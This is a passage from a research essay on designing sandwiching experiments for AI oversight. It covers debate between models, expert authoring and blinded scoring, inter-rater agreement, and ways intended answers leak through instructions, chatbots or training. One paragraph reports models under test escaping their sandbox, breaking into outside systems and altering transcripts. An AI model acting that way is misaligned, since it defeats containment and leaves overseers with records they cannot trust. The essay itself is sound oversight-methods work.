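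Whether that is enough to change people's minds is less certain. Let a be the share of supervisors who read the instruction correctly at first, c the share of misreaders whom debate corrects, and h the share of correct readers whom it misleads. After the debate, the share with the right reading is

a(1 − h) + (1 − a)c.

Among Rahman and colleagues' most confident judges, c was 33 per cent and h was 13 per cent. If 20 per cent of supervisors start with the right reading, debate at these rates would raise the share to 44 per cent. That is a big improvement, but a reward model trained on the resulting judgments would still tend to favour the wrong list. At least 31 per cent of supervisors would have to start with the right reading for a majority to hold it after debate. These rates come from judgments of claims about a disease, where there were sources to cite, so they could be quite different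 for judgments about the meaning of a word.

The benefit of more persuasive debaters is also untested on questions about intent. Khan and colleagues found that their model judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. The stronger debaters used more verified quotations. When there is little to quote, a more skilful advocate might invent a more plausible account of what the doctor wanted. Group voting worked well for Carro and colleagues, but it might fail here too, because voting reinforces a mistake that most people share.

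An experiment on intent would need to change two features of these studies. Khan and colleagues chose 21 of their 30 judges partly by how well the judges agreed with one another, to avoid using the correct answers. On divergent items, that method would favour people who share the common misreading. In all of these human studies, the researchers also supplied the two answers, one of which was always right. An experiment on intent cannot do this without giving away part of the expert's record, so the model has to propose the readings itself. If neither reading is the one the doctor intended, the judge cannot choose correctly.

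Another possibility is that people need the alternative reading but not the arguments. Researchers could test this by showing one group of supervisors the doctor's message alone, a second the message with the model's two proposed readings, a third the readings with quotations, and a fourth the full debate. If the second group does as well as the fourth, supervising with a list of possible meanings would take less effort and give a dishonest advocate less opportunity to mislead anyone.

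## Recruiting and blinding the experts

A study of intent needs experts to write the instructions, show that other experts understand them, and judge whether the trained models did what the writers meant. That judgment is needed however the supervisors arrive at their reading of the instructions. Bowman and colleagues could do without experts because they had answer keys.

### Author, reader and scorer

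The author writes an instruction and records what she means by it. An independent reader from the same field interprets the instruction without contacting her, as in the expert pilot. After training, a scorer judges whether each output matches the author's record.

An expert can do all three jobs in the same experiment, but only one of them for any given instruction. The doctor who asked for the patients with acute back pain cannot test whether her request is clear, because she knows what she meant. A colleague who misread it, and wrote that she wanted the patients in the most pain, might be reluctant to mark down a model for the same mistake. Anyone who has seen the record already knows the answer, so they cannot read the instruction blind. With 150 instructions and three groups of doctors, each group could write 50, read another 50 and score the remaining 50.

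It is less obvious whether authors should score outputs for their own instructions. The doctor knows best what she meant, but a persuasive output could sway her, and she may want her request to look clear. It is safer for other experts to do the routine marking from her record. She can then settle their disagreements and check a random sample of the rest.

Readers and scorers should share the author's working background as well as her profession. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) had eight researchers judge search results for real queries, and those from outside the United States generally had trouble with American subjects. One query asked for the meaning of "dog day afternoon", which is both a phrase and a film title. Doctors can misunderstand each other in the same way. A British doctor who asks for "everyone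 seen at the surgery on Monday" means the clinic, but an American colleague would probably think of operations.

Researchers should pay readers and scorers for their time, not for agreeing with anyone. A bonus for matching the author would tempt readers to look for the trick in each item, and a bonus for matching other scorers would reward whichever verdict most people are likely to give. Scoring alone would take about 67 hours in total if two scorers each marked four answers to each of 100 instructions, since that makes 800 verdicts at five minutes each. Writing and reading the instructions would take additional time.

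Some of the instructions will also turn out to be unusable. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had experts check questions and worked solutions for research on oversight. The experts marked 222 of 319 medical exam samples as unambiguous and ready to use, and 382 of 396 samples based on GPQA Diamond. Scientists wrote the GPQA questions to test models, which may explain the difference. At the medical rate, researchers would need about 144 candidate instructions to get 100 usable ones.

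### What the author records beforehand

Before any model produces an output, the author gives a dated record to someone who takes no part in training or scoring. For the doctor's request, the record might contain the following.

| Entry | The doctor's record |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "List the patients with acute back pain." |
| Context | The clinic's records for March, which give the date each patient's pain began and a pain score out of ten |
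| Purpose | To see how many new cases the clinic is getting |
| Intended answer | Every patient whose pain began less than six weeks before the visit, however mild |
| Acceptable variants | Any order or layout; a separate note of patients with no start date |
| Borderline cases | A new episode counts if the patient had been free of pain for at least six months |
| Tempting wrong readings | The patients with the highest pain scores; the patients who need urgent treatment |

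The purpose matters because people can imagine different reasons for the same request. Parry and colleagues took their queries from a collection based on Bing search logs, which did not record what the users had wanted, so each judge wrote a description of the likely user. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (difficulty speaking clearly), one judge imagined a patient's brother or sister who wanted to know what to expect. The other judge rejected nearly every result, having imagined a medical user who already knew both terms and wanted only the connection between them. Judgments on this query agreed barely more often than chance.

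People can agree about the purpose and still disagree about individual results. When a user asked whether Charles de Gaulle airport was in "main Paris", both judges thought the ideal answer would give a distance or a travel time. But one also gave some credit to pages about the cost of the journey, while the other required at least a mention of where the airport was. Judges also differed over passages that answered "do goldfish grow" but referred to the fish only as "they". An author can prevent such disputes by deciding borderline cases in advance and saying whether an output must make sense on its own.

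The list of tempting wrong readings helps scorers identify why an output is wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues point out that most research on oversight measures whether judges reach the right verdict, and much less of it measures whether they have found the real fault. Scorers should therefore record which meaning an output followed as well as whether it was acceptable, so that a misread date does not count as a misreading of "acute".

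Even a good record will not remove all disagreement. Parry and colleagues gave their judges fixed descriptions of the user's intent for three queries, and concluded that ambiguous wording in the queries was still the main cause of disagreement. This is weak evidence, because the improvements they report are mostly differences between harder and easier queries, so we can infer little from them about the effect of the descriptions.

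### Whether another expert can replace the author

Authors are busy and may leave the project, so it would be convenient if a second expert could decide what their instructions meant. Researchers who evaluate search engines have studied this substitution for decades because they also need people to judge whether a result is what someone wanted.

*Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) compared three groups of judges: experts who had written the search topics, experts who had not, and non-experts who had not written them either. The groups agreed very little, and the search systems' scores and rankings differed slightly but consistently depending on who had judged the results. The researchers prefer judges who wrote the topics and conclude that non-experts may be unable to replace them. The study also appears under a slightly different list of authors (Soboroff, Bailey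 and colleagues, 2008, *Relevance assessment*). That version concludes more mildly that non-experts may be able to substitute if researchers are cautious about comparing systems.

Other studies found that rankings of search systems barely changed. When Parry and colleagues replaced the original judgments with various mixtures of old and new ones, the average rank correlation was 0.90 (1 would mean an identical order). Systems built on large language models, or trained to copy them, changed rank the most. An earlier study of news searches reported a correlation of 0.89. If a sandwiching experiment worked the same way, substitute experts could reliably show which method was better, even if they got the individual scores wrong.

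That depends on where the substitutes make their mistakes. Suppose a model follows the author's intent on a share r of divergent items and the lay reading on the rest, and the scorer holds the lay reading on a share s. If the scorer's misreadings are unrelated to the model's, the model's expected score is

(1 − s)r + s(1 − r).

With s at 30 per cent, a model that is right 90 per cent of the time scores 66, and one that is right 40 per cent of the time scores 46. The better model still ranks higher, but the gap shrinks from 50 points to 20. However, the scorer will probably misread the same difficult items as everyone else. If all of the scorer's misreadings fall on items that the weaker model also misread, that model scores 70, while the better one still scores 66. A substitute who shares some of the supervisors' misunderstandings could therefore make harmful training look successful.

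The Legal Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of public tests for search systems, combined a single authority with many substitutes. Teams searched the emails of Enron, the collapsed energy company, for everything the other side in an imaginary lawsuit had requested. *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* (Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2009) describes how each request had one Topic Authority, a senior lawyer whose interpretation was final. *Overview of the TREC 2010 Legal Track* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2010) justifies this on the grounds that only the interpretation of the client and its lawyers matters in a real lawsuit. Teams could usually question the Topic Authority for up to ten hours, and most used less than half of that. Teams that spent longer tended to get better results, but this could have been due to chance.

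In 2009, law students, other volunteers and professional reviewers judged a sample of about 49,000 documents, using written guidelines based on the Topic Authorities' advice. Teams could then appeal judgments to the Topic Authority. *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) reports that the teams appealed about 3,000 judgments and won 89 per cent of the appeals. The successful appeals overturned about 5 per cent of all judgments, but 29 per cent of the judgments that a document was covered by the request.

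When Grossman and Cormack examined a sample of the overturned judgments, they clearly sided with the Topic Authority in nearly 90 per cent of cases and considered only about 5 per cent arguable. They had expected most of the overturned judgments to be debatable, but concluded that most disagreements came from simple human error.

Grossman and Cormack were not neutral observers, since Grossman had been one of the seven Topic Authorities and a team from Cormack's university had appealed against about half of the overturned judgments. Their claim that an email containing the words "I'll be shredding 'till 11am" could only concern the destruction of documents also looks too certain, because the email was sent in January and the writer might have meant snowboarding. Even so, the difference from the search queries is suggestive, because judges with no statement of the user's intent imagined different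 users, whereas reviewers with guidance from a recognised authority mostly made slips that could be caught on a second look.

Other experts can therefore do most of the scoring if they have the author's record, two of them mark each output, and the author settles the doubtful cases. These experts may still misunderstand the task. In the Legal Track, one volunteer accepted 64 per cent of a batch of documents, compared with an average of 9 per cent in the other batches for that request. Hedin and colleagues suspect that this person was looking for documents that fitted any of the seven requests instead of the one assigned. A short test on documents with known verdicts would probably have revealed the misunderstanding before marking began.

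For another request, one team made no appeals and the other made very few. Hedin and colleagues considered those results unreliable because many mistakes had probably gone unchallenged. The next year, the organisers had two reviewers judge about a tenth of the messages and sent the Topic Authority some judgments that nobody had appealed. The author in a sandwiching experiment likewise needs to check a random sample of the verdicts that scorers agree on, because two scorers can make the same mistake.

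### Measuring agreement between experts

Two experts who both favour the same reading will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

kappa = (P − E) / (1 − E),

where P is the share of items on which they agree. E is the share on which they would agree if they made their choices independently, with each expert picking each reading as often as before.

Suppose two doctors interpret 100 instructions, each with two possible readings, and agree on 80. If each doctor picks each reading half the time, the agreement expected by chance, E, is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.60. If both pick the everyday reading 80 per cent of the time, E rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa falls to (0.8 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

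The lower figure reflects a real weakness. In the second case, the doctors agree on the everyday reading for 70 instructions and on the technical reading for 10, and they disagree about 20. Each doctor chooses the technical reading 20 times, and the other agrees on only 10 of those. If the researchers mainly want to know whether experts recognise technical meanings, the 80 per cent agreement figure is far too favourable.

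The same thing happened in the search study. One pair of new judges gave the same verdict on 89 per cent of results when the only choice was between relevant and not relevant, but their kappa was 0.47. In all four pairs, the new judges agreed with each other more than with the original judge. This shows that two readers can agree with each other considerably more than with a third person, who in a sandwiching experiment could be the author. It doesn't show that the new judges were wrong, because the original judge had not written the queries either.

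Kappa can also be very low for good readers. Suppose every instruction is divergent and the author always meant the technical sense. A doctor who identifies the author's meaning on 80 of 100 items has a P of 0.8, but E is also 0.8 because the author never chooses anything else, so kappa is zero. To compare readers with the author's record, researchers should report the percentage correct, separately for divergent and non-divergent items. Kappa is more useful for comparing two readers or two scorers, neither of whom holds the answer.

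Researchers also need a reasonable number of instructions. With 100, the margin of error is about ±0.16 for the kappa of 0.60 and about ±0.25 for 0.375, so an apparent difference between two pairs of experts may be noise.

Simple marking schemes make agreement easier. The search judges used four grades, from not relevant to perfectly relevant, and in a pilot they had trouble saying what separated relevant texts from highly relevant ones. In the main study, a three-judge version of kappa ranged across the groups from 0.17 to 0.28 with four grades, and from 0.31 to 0.44 when the researchers reduced the grades to two. Scorers in an experiment on intent could choose among "matches the intended answer", "follows another reading" and "cannot tell", and leave finer quality judgments for a separate question.

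### The ceiling for the model

Independent readers see the same words as the model and have the training to understand them, so the share of items on which they recover the author's meaning is a reasonable estimate of the best score researchers can expect from the model. If readers recover 82 per cent of the intended meanings and the model also scores 82, it has understood the instructions about as well as a competent colleague would, and researchers should not attribute the missing 18 points to the supervisors.

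The readers who helped to select the items cannot provide this figure, because researchers keep the items on which those readers happened to do well. Suppose a doctor has a 90 per cent chance of understanding each instruction in one half of the candidates and a 60 per cent chance in the other half. Suppose also that an instruction passes the test of recoverable intent if at least four of five doctors understand it. Those five doctors will have been right about 91 per cent of the time on the instructions that pass. New doctors will be right only about 82 per cent of the time on the same instructions, because about a quarter of those instructions are hard ones that passed by luck.

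The new readers should work under the same conditions as the model. If they only explain what the doctor wanted while the model has to produce the list, they avoid mistakes in reading dates or copying names. It is better to have them carry out the instruction and to mix their answers with the models' outputs for scoring. If scorers then wrongly reject 5 per cent of good answers, this lowers the ceiling set by the readers as well as the model's score.

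Readers also must not have access to earlier answers. Parry and colleagues told their judges that others had already graded the search results, but not what the grades were. The judges could look up unfamiliar subjects only through a search engine the researchers had chosen, because an ordinary one might have led them to the original judgments.

A model can score higher than the readers. Parry and colleagues scored their new judges as if they were a search system, measuring how well their combined choices matched the original judgments. The humans scored 0.81 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the top ten results, and the best systems scored between 0.78 and 0.80. The researchers warn that a system scoring much above 0.81 might have learned the original judges' opinions without becoming better at search. In a sandwiching experiment, the model is supposed to find the author's opinion,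 so a score above the readers' could be genuine. But the model could also have had access to the answers, or the experimenters could have revised their method until it suited these particular authors. The experimenters should rule out both before crediting the model with unusual insight.

Authors' consistency sets a stricter limit. Some weeks after an author submits her record, researchers can show her the instructions again, without the record, and ask what they mean. If she gives a different answer for 3 out of 100 instructions, those 3 have no settled meaning, and even a model that understood her perfectly could not match both answers. Researchers should drop those instructions before scoring any outputs.

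### Blinding the scorers

Scorers who know which method produced each output may unintentionally favour one method. Medical researchers often hide from assessors which treatment each patient received, for the same reason. This bias would probably leave most clear verdicts unchanged, but it might change borderline ones. If 10 per cent of each method's outputs are borderline, and a scorer accepts 70 per cent of these from the favoured method and 30 per cent from the other, the bias adds 4 percentage points to the difference between their acceptance rates.

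The Legal Track introduced a blind procedure in 2010. Until then, teams had sent the Topic Authority a written case for each appeal, which drew attention to the important part of a long document. Some teams found writing these cases burdensome, and others argued that knowing the first verdict and the proposed alternative might influence the decision. The organisers therefore gave the Topic Authorities only the documents, so they could not tell what the reviewer had decided, what the appealing team wanted, or whether anyone had appealed. The drawback was that they had to find the relevant passage themselves.

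To blind the experts in a sandwiching experiment, a coordinator who does no scoring collects four answers to each instruction: one from the untrained model, one from the model trained on lay feedback, one from a model trained by experts, and one from an independent reader. Each answer gets a random code, and only the coordinator has the list that connects codes to sources.

Codes are not enough to blind the experts if the answers look different. Training can change the length and tone of a model's answers as well as its grasp of an instruction, and a busy doctor's answer will probably lack a chatbot's polite opening and headings. The coordinator should put every answer into the same layout and remove greetings and offers of further help. This is easy for a list of patients but risky for a page of advice, where a small wording change could alter the meaning. Somebody who does not know the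 intended answer should compare the edited versions with the originals. If style cannot be removed without changing the substance, it is better to keep the style and report the problem.

The coordinator then shuffles the answers so that no scorer sees two answers to the same instruction. A scorer who saw the untrained and trained models' answers side by side might work out which was which, and would probably compare them with each other instead of with the record. With eight scorers, each can mark one answer to each of the 100 instructions, 25 from each source, and every answer still receives two independent verdicts.

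Scorers need the instruction, its context and the author's record, but they don't need to know that lay people supervised one of the models, what those people decided, or what the researchers expect to find. The researchers can truthfully say that the study concerns answers to professional requests, and explain the rest afterwards. The list of tempting wrong readings could reveal the hypothesis, so it should include several kinds of mistake and label none of them as the lay reading. The coordinator can pass scorers' questions to the author without saying where the output came from.

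Researchers can test whether the blinding worked by asking scorers to guess the source of each answer. With four equally common sources, a scorer guessing at random would get about 50 of 200 answers right, and would get more than 62 right only about 2 per cent of the time. More than 62 correct guesses would therefore suggest that something revealed the sources.

If scorers have to guess who wrote each answer while they are still marking, they will start thinking about methods. If they guess after marking, they may assume that the good answers came from experts, and be right because the experts' answers were better. One solution is to wait until all the marking is finished, then show the scorers new answers without the author's record and ask them to guess from style alone.

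### What blinding cannot hide

Some clues are part of what the experiment measures. If lay feedback teaches a model to treat "acute" as "severe", its list of patients will reflect that mistake however carefully the coordinator edits it, and an experienced doctor may guess that someone without medical training was involved. Researchers cannot remove this clue without removing the mistake, but they can reduce its influence by having scorers apply criteria that the author fixed before she saw any output.

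Authors will recognise their own instructions, and may remember what they wrote in the record. They can still be blind to the source of an output and to the other scorers' verdicts. Even with this blinding, their judgments may change. After the 2009 Legal Track, Cormack disputed one of the rulings Grossman had made as Topic Authority and thought nine others arguable. Grossman judged the ten documents again, in random order and without seeing her earlier decisions. She repeated five of her rulings, reversed three, and called two documents arguable, an option she had not had the first time.

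These were the ten most doubtful of about 100 rulings, so they are weak evidence of how often she would change her mind in general. She had also made her original decisions after teams submitted written arguments, which may have influenced her, or she may have found the documents equally hard both times. Either way, an author's memory and judgment are not reliable enough to replace a written record. If an author accepts an output that her written record excludes, the researchers should score it by the record and report her change of mind separately.

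The researchers usually hope a particular method will succeed, and they still have choices to make after scoring, such as how to treat an item that both scorers marked "cannot tell". They can make those choices and write the full analysis while the codes still hide the sources, and ask the coordinator for the list only when nothing remains to be decided.

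## How intended answers leak, and how to stop it

Blinding the scorers protects their verdicts, but it doesn't prevent leakage, which occurs when information about the intended answers reaches the supervisors or the model by any route before scoring. Suppose a research assistant accidentally tells the supervisors that the doctor uses "acute back pain" to mean pain that began recently. The supervisors will then reward the right lists, and the trained model will do well. The experiment will seem to show that lay people can supervise a model on medical instructions, even though the assistant gave the supervisors the answer.

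### Leaked answers and general knowledge

Whether a fact is a leak depends on where it appears, because the experiment assumes that the model knows medicine and the supervisors don't.

| Information | If the supervisors get it | If the model gets it |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic's records, which come with the request | No leak | No leak |
| The medical meaning of "acute" | Leak, unless the model under test told them | No leak |
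| Doctors' explanations of similar requests | Leak | Leak |
| The doctor's record of what she meant | Leak | Leak |

The exception in the second row matters because the supervisors' whole purpose is to get knowledge out of the model. If they ask it what "acute" means and believe the answer, the method has succeeded.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) counts a model's earlier access to information as contamination only when it lets the model reach its score by some means other than the ability the test claims to measure. A model that learned the medical sense of "acute" from textbooks is using knowledge it should have. But if it has read the doctor's record, its score no longer shows whether it can interpret her request.

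### What researchers tell the supervisors

A person who knows the answers can give them away while explaining the task, even without stating any. A tip such as "check whether a word has a technical meaning" would point supervisors to the difficulty in most divergent items, and a worked example would do so even faster.

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, measured how closely crowd workers follow the examples in their instructions. Across 14 sets of test questions written by workers, an average of 73 per cent of the examples followed one dominant word pattern, and so did about 61 per cent of the workers' questions. When the researchers collected questions for two of the sets without giving examples, the pattern was much rarer. These workers were writing questions, not judging answers, so the size of the effect could differ for supervisors.

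Guidelines are safest when their writer has never seen the authors' records and uses examples from another field that show only how to use the software and give feedback. However, supervisors then get less help and will make more mistakes with the rating scale. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each worker a different random sample from a varied pool of examples. That would reduce imitation of any one example, but it wouldn't help here if experts had written the whole pool, because supervisors would learn the technical meanings from every sample.

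Qualification tests can also leak intended answers, especially when another firm runs them. Bowman and colleagues left qualification, training and payment to Surge AI, the company that supplied their participants. A test leaks answers if it includes items from the experiment or if candidates learn which of their answers were right. Selecting the candidates who best match an expert's key is also a leak, because those supervisors will share some of the expert's knowledge without having been told anything. Researchers should therefore see every test and training document, and forbid the firm to select people for doing well on specialist items. This takes time and removes one of the firm's usual quality checks.

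Intended answers leak most directly through feedback after each item. The answers that Bowman and colleagues revealed may have taught their participants little, because the questions covered so many subjects that one answer rarely helped with another. Instructions chosen for their technical meanings have much more in common. A supervisor who learns that "acute" meant "recent" in one instruction might distrust every familiar word in later ones. The remedy is to reveal nothing until the end and let people practise on a different task, as Bowman's group planned to do in later work, but supervisors then have less chance to learn which ways of questioning the model work on this kind of instruction.

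A bonus for correct answers also gives supervisors feedback. If researchers pay a dollar for each correct judgment every week, a supervisor who judged one instruction that week learns whether they were right. One who judged ten learns how many they got right, and could work out more by comparing payments with a colleague. A bonus also gives people a reason to look for the answers elsewhere. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026) is a registered trial that should show how strong this effect is. It randomly varies the base pay and bonuses of about 3,000 online workers and measures who uses AI, but it runs until 31 December 2026.

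Until then, it seems wise to pay participants by the hour, or to hold back any bonus until they have submitted all their judgments. Flat pay may weaken their motivation. Bowman's participants earned at least $20 an hour with no direct reward for correct answers, and the researchers thought they all made a serious effort, but the sample was only ten people.

Supervisors will also ask the staff questions, such as whether the doctor wants the worst cases first. Someone who knows the answer can reveal it by hesitating. Bowman and colleagues talked with their participants at length and ran many trials in-house, so they used only the development portion of each question set and left the test portion unread. In an experiment on intent, a person who has not seen the records should answer in writing, send every reply to all the supervisors, and decline to discuss what an instruction means. The drawback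 is that a supervisor who finds a genuine mistake, such as a missing file, has to wait while someone else fixes it.

### Web search and AI assistants

Anyone with a phone can look up "acute". Researchers can forbid this, but the rule is hard to enforce online. Software can record when a participant leaves the page, but people do that for many reasons. Xu and Malkin (2026) tried to identify suspected chatbot users this way in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, but they got many false alarms and missed many of the users. A more reliable safeguard is a room with computers that can open only the model and a fixed set of general references. This costs more and is less realistic, because most people who supervise a model at work can search the web.

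A chatbot is more likely than a dictionary to leak the intended answer. A supervisor has to suspect that "acute" has another meaning before looking it up, but one who pastes the whole request into a chatbot may get the right interpretation without suspecting anything. The experiment would then measure how well one model supervises another.

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gave the first estimate of how often crowd workers use chatbots to do their tasks. The researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise abstracts of medical papers. They trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones people wrote before ChatGPT existed, then applied it to the workers' 46 summaries. It labelled as human all five summaries that workers typed without pasting anything, so it probably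 raised few false alarms. But the researchers chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot.

*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) repeated the task on Prolific, a platform designed for research. Later studies used more typical work. Xu and Malkin ran a survey about drones and flagged people who copied questions and pasted in outside text, or who admitted using AI. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) checked whether 928 participants had pressed enough keys to have typed their answers. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) observed AI use directly by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to the times of their Prolific tasks.

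| Study | Platform and date of the work | Estimated AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, summaries | Mechanical Turk, June 2023 | 33–46% of summaries |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, repeat | Prolific, July 2023 | about 30% of summaries |
| Asher and colleagues | Prolific, May–July 2025 | about 9% of participants |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, July–August 2025 | 8% of participants |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, July–August 2025 | 84% of participants |
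| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, December 2022–February 2026 | 1% of submissions |

The estimates vary mainly because the platforms and tasks differ. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes studies from one lab in which up to 45 per cent of submissions had evidently passed through a chatbot.

The 1 per cent figure covers some 713,000 submissions and is the best evidence on ordinary research tasks, but supervising a model is a different kind of task. Sehgal and colleagues found that workers used ChatGPT more often on longer and better-paid tasks, and supervision would probably take longer and pay more. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, and much of the supervisors' feedback would take that form. The study could also have missed a lot of AI use, since 76.5 per cent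 of the workers regularly used other AI services that the researchers could not see.

Even occasional use matters if it is concentrated. Five per cent of the workers accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions, so an experiment with 20 supervisors might easily include one heavy user. Suppose that lay people interpret a set of divergent items correctly 20 per cent of the time and a chatbot does so 90 per cent of the time. If a share u of judgments comes from the chatbot, the share of correct judgments is

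0.2 + 0.7u.

At 9 per cent use, 26 per cent of judgments would be correct, which would barely affect the result. At 84 per cent use, 79 per cent would be correct. Above 43 per cent use, most judgments would be correct, and the reward model would learn the medical meanings that lay people had missed.

Asking people not to use AI helps somewhat. In the repeat study by Veselovsky and colleagues, estimated use fell from 28 to 16 per cent when the researchers directly asked workers not to use AI and showed the text as an image they could not copy. But summaries from workers who received the request kept fewer of the essential keywords, even when the classifier judged them human-written. Xu and Malkin flagged four of 50 Prolific participants in their ordinary survey and none of 50 after a similar request, a difference that could be due to chance.

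Disabling copy and paste is less attractive. When Xu and Malkin did so on Mechanical Turk, 29 per cent of the responses were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. Another 14 per cent lacked keystroke data, which suggests that some participants had tampered with the page. Blocking pasting also removes one of the best signs of chatbot use, as Veselovsky and colleagues point out. Researchers can't rely on confessions either, because only 11 of the 31 workers flagged by the strictest checks in that study admitted to using a chatbot.

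Payment rules currently offer little deterrent. Sehgal and colleagues identified 60 submissions in which workers had used ChatGPT despite an explicit ban and researchers had decided whether to pay. The workers were paid for all 60. Fully automated respondents seem to be rarer, but some of the evidence comes from Prolific itself. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outsiders cannot verify the firm's claims because it has not shared its detection tool.

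A supervisor can also read a chatbot's opinion on a phone and then click a rating, which leaves no suspicious keystrokes. For the main experiment, researchers would therefore do better to hire a few supervisors and have them work in a monitored room. This limits recruitment to people who live nearby and can spare the time, and having fewer supervisors makes the results less precise. If the work has to be online, researchers should use a research platform, ask people plainly not to use AI, leave pasting enabled and record any pastes.

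### Contact between participants

One retired nurse in a group chat could correct everybody's reading of "acute", and the supervisors' votes would then look like independent agreement even though most of them came from her. Accounts that seem independent may also belong to one person. In the survey by Xu and Malkin, 41 per cent of Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. Asher and colleagues found that participants who had outsourced their answers were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with another participant. Neither result shows whether people were conferring or one person was running several accounts, but either would make a vote unreliable.

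Researchers can give supervisors different items in different orders and accept only one person from each IP address. Each instruction then gets fewer judgments, which makes its majority vote less reliable. The address limit also excludes honest people who share a connection, such as housemates and colleagues.

### How answers reach the model

According to Angulo and colleagues, keeping test items private prevents only one of five kinds of leak, in which the items themselves get into the training data. In the doctor's case, the model might still have learned from documents she used to write the request, or from a later report in which her clinic explains how it counted new cases. It might also have trained on many similar puzzles and learned to pick the technical sense whenever a common word has one. Finally, it might find her record during the experiment.

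Published items are a poor choice because the model may already have trained on similar ones. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that multiple-choice questions like theirs are fairly common on the web, so their model had, in effect, some training for the task. Newly written instructions are safer, but piloting them on a closed model can expose them. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) reports the concern that developers collect training data from the text people send to closed models, as well as from web pages. Running the pilot on a model the researchers host themselves avoids this, though such a model may be less capable than the best commercial ones.

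Researchers can't count on detecting exposure afterwards. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites a method that examines a model's internal activity to tell which test items it has seen. When the model had seen items only once or twice, the method scored 54 and 52 on a scale where 50 is guessing. The paper recommends two easy precautions when writing the items. Researchers can set aside a random portion as a matched counterpart to the set in use, and they can include a canary, a unique string that makes it easier to find the documents in training data or show that a model has seen them.

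A model that can use files or the web may also find the answers itself. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models being tested for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into outside systems. Accounts differ on whether the break-in reached an answer key, but the models had altered the transcripts, so the transcripts were no longer reliable evidence. The instruction writers' records of their intended answers should therefore stay on a computer with no network connection. This makes scoring a little slower, but it is worth the delay because the safeguard doesn't depend on the model obeying an instruction not to look.

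Earlier fine-tuning is harder to control. A commercial assistant may have trained on doctors' answers to similar requests, and its developer may not publish the details. Developers also use larger models to generate training data for smaller ones, so expert-written material can reach a model second-hand. This can spoil an experiment on whether lay people can draw out knowledge that the model doesn't readily use, because expert examples may already have drawn it out. It matters less if the researchers want to know whether lay feedback damages a correct reading, however the model came by that reading. For the first purpose, a model with documented training is a better starting point, even if it is less capable and more awkward in conversation.

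Expert judgments can also enter during the experiment. Zhou and colleagues introduced them openly by training with a reward computed from the hidden specification. They enter less visibly when researchers save 20 copies of the model at different stages of training and keep the one that experts score highest, even if no expert's answer is in the training data. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the stopping point in advance or choosing a copy by the lay supervisors' judgments alone. The model chosen by lay supervisors may well be worse, because on divergent items the supervisors will favour copies that share their misreading. The result should include this effect, because it is part of what lay supervision would produce without experts.

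### The leak through the outer loop

Choosing among methods in the outer loop, after experts have scored them, has the same effect as choosing among copies. Suppose researchers test ten methods, and each has a true accuracy of 60 per cent. If experts score each method on its own 100 items, chance will make the scores vary with a standard deviation of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points.

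The highest of ten such scores lies on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best observed score will therefore average

60 + 1.54 × 4.9 ≈ 67.5 per cent.

There is an 86 per cent chance that at least one of the methods will score 65 or more. Researchers who report only the highest-scoring method will appear to have gained 7.5 points, even though all the methods are equally good and nobody has seen an answer they shouldn't have.

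Scoring all ten methods on the same 100 items would usually reduce this effect, because an unusually easy set raises every score. But reusing the items can also leak the experts' knowledge into a method. For example, if the experts report that the model keeps listing the patients in most pain, the researchers may add a warning about medical terms to the next version of the guidelines. The method then improves on these items, but it may do no better on instructions from a different profession.

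*Toward a theory of Evaluability* discusses results that researchers have read as evidence that decades of reuse did not make a benchmark's scores misleading. The benchmark's size may be part of the explanation. With 10,000 items for each method, the winner in the example would gain only about 0.75 points by chance, but a sandwiching experiment is unlikely to have that many items because experts have to write and score each one by hand.

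The remedy is a sealed set of expert items that the experimenters score once. Other authors write the items, which the coordinator withholds from anyone developing the method. The researchers finish the method, the model and the analysis plan before the coordinator opens the set. In the example, the winning method would then score 60 per cent on average, however well it had done before.

Preparing a sealed set mostly takes experts' time. With 100 sealed items, the margin of error on a score of 60 per cent is about ±10 points, and halving it takes 400 items. The set also loses its value once the researchers have seen the result. If the result disappoints them, they may try a second method on another 100 items and report only the better score. When both methods have a true accuracy of 60 per cent, that reported score will average 62.8 per cent. Each further attempt therefore needs its own sealed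 set, and the report should include the first result.

### Testing for leaks

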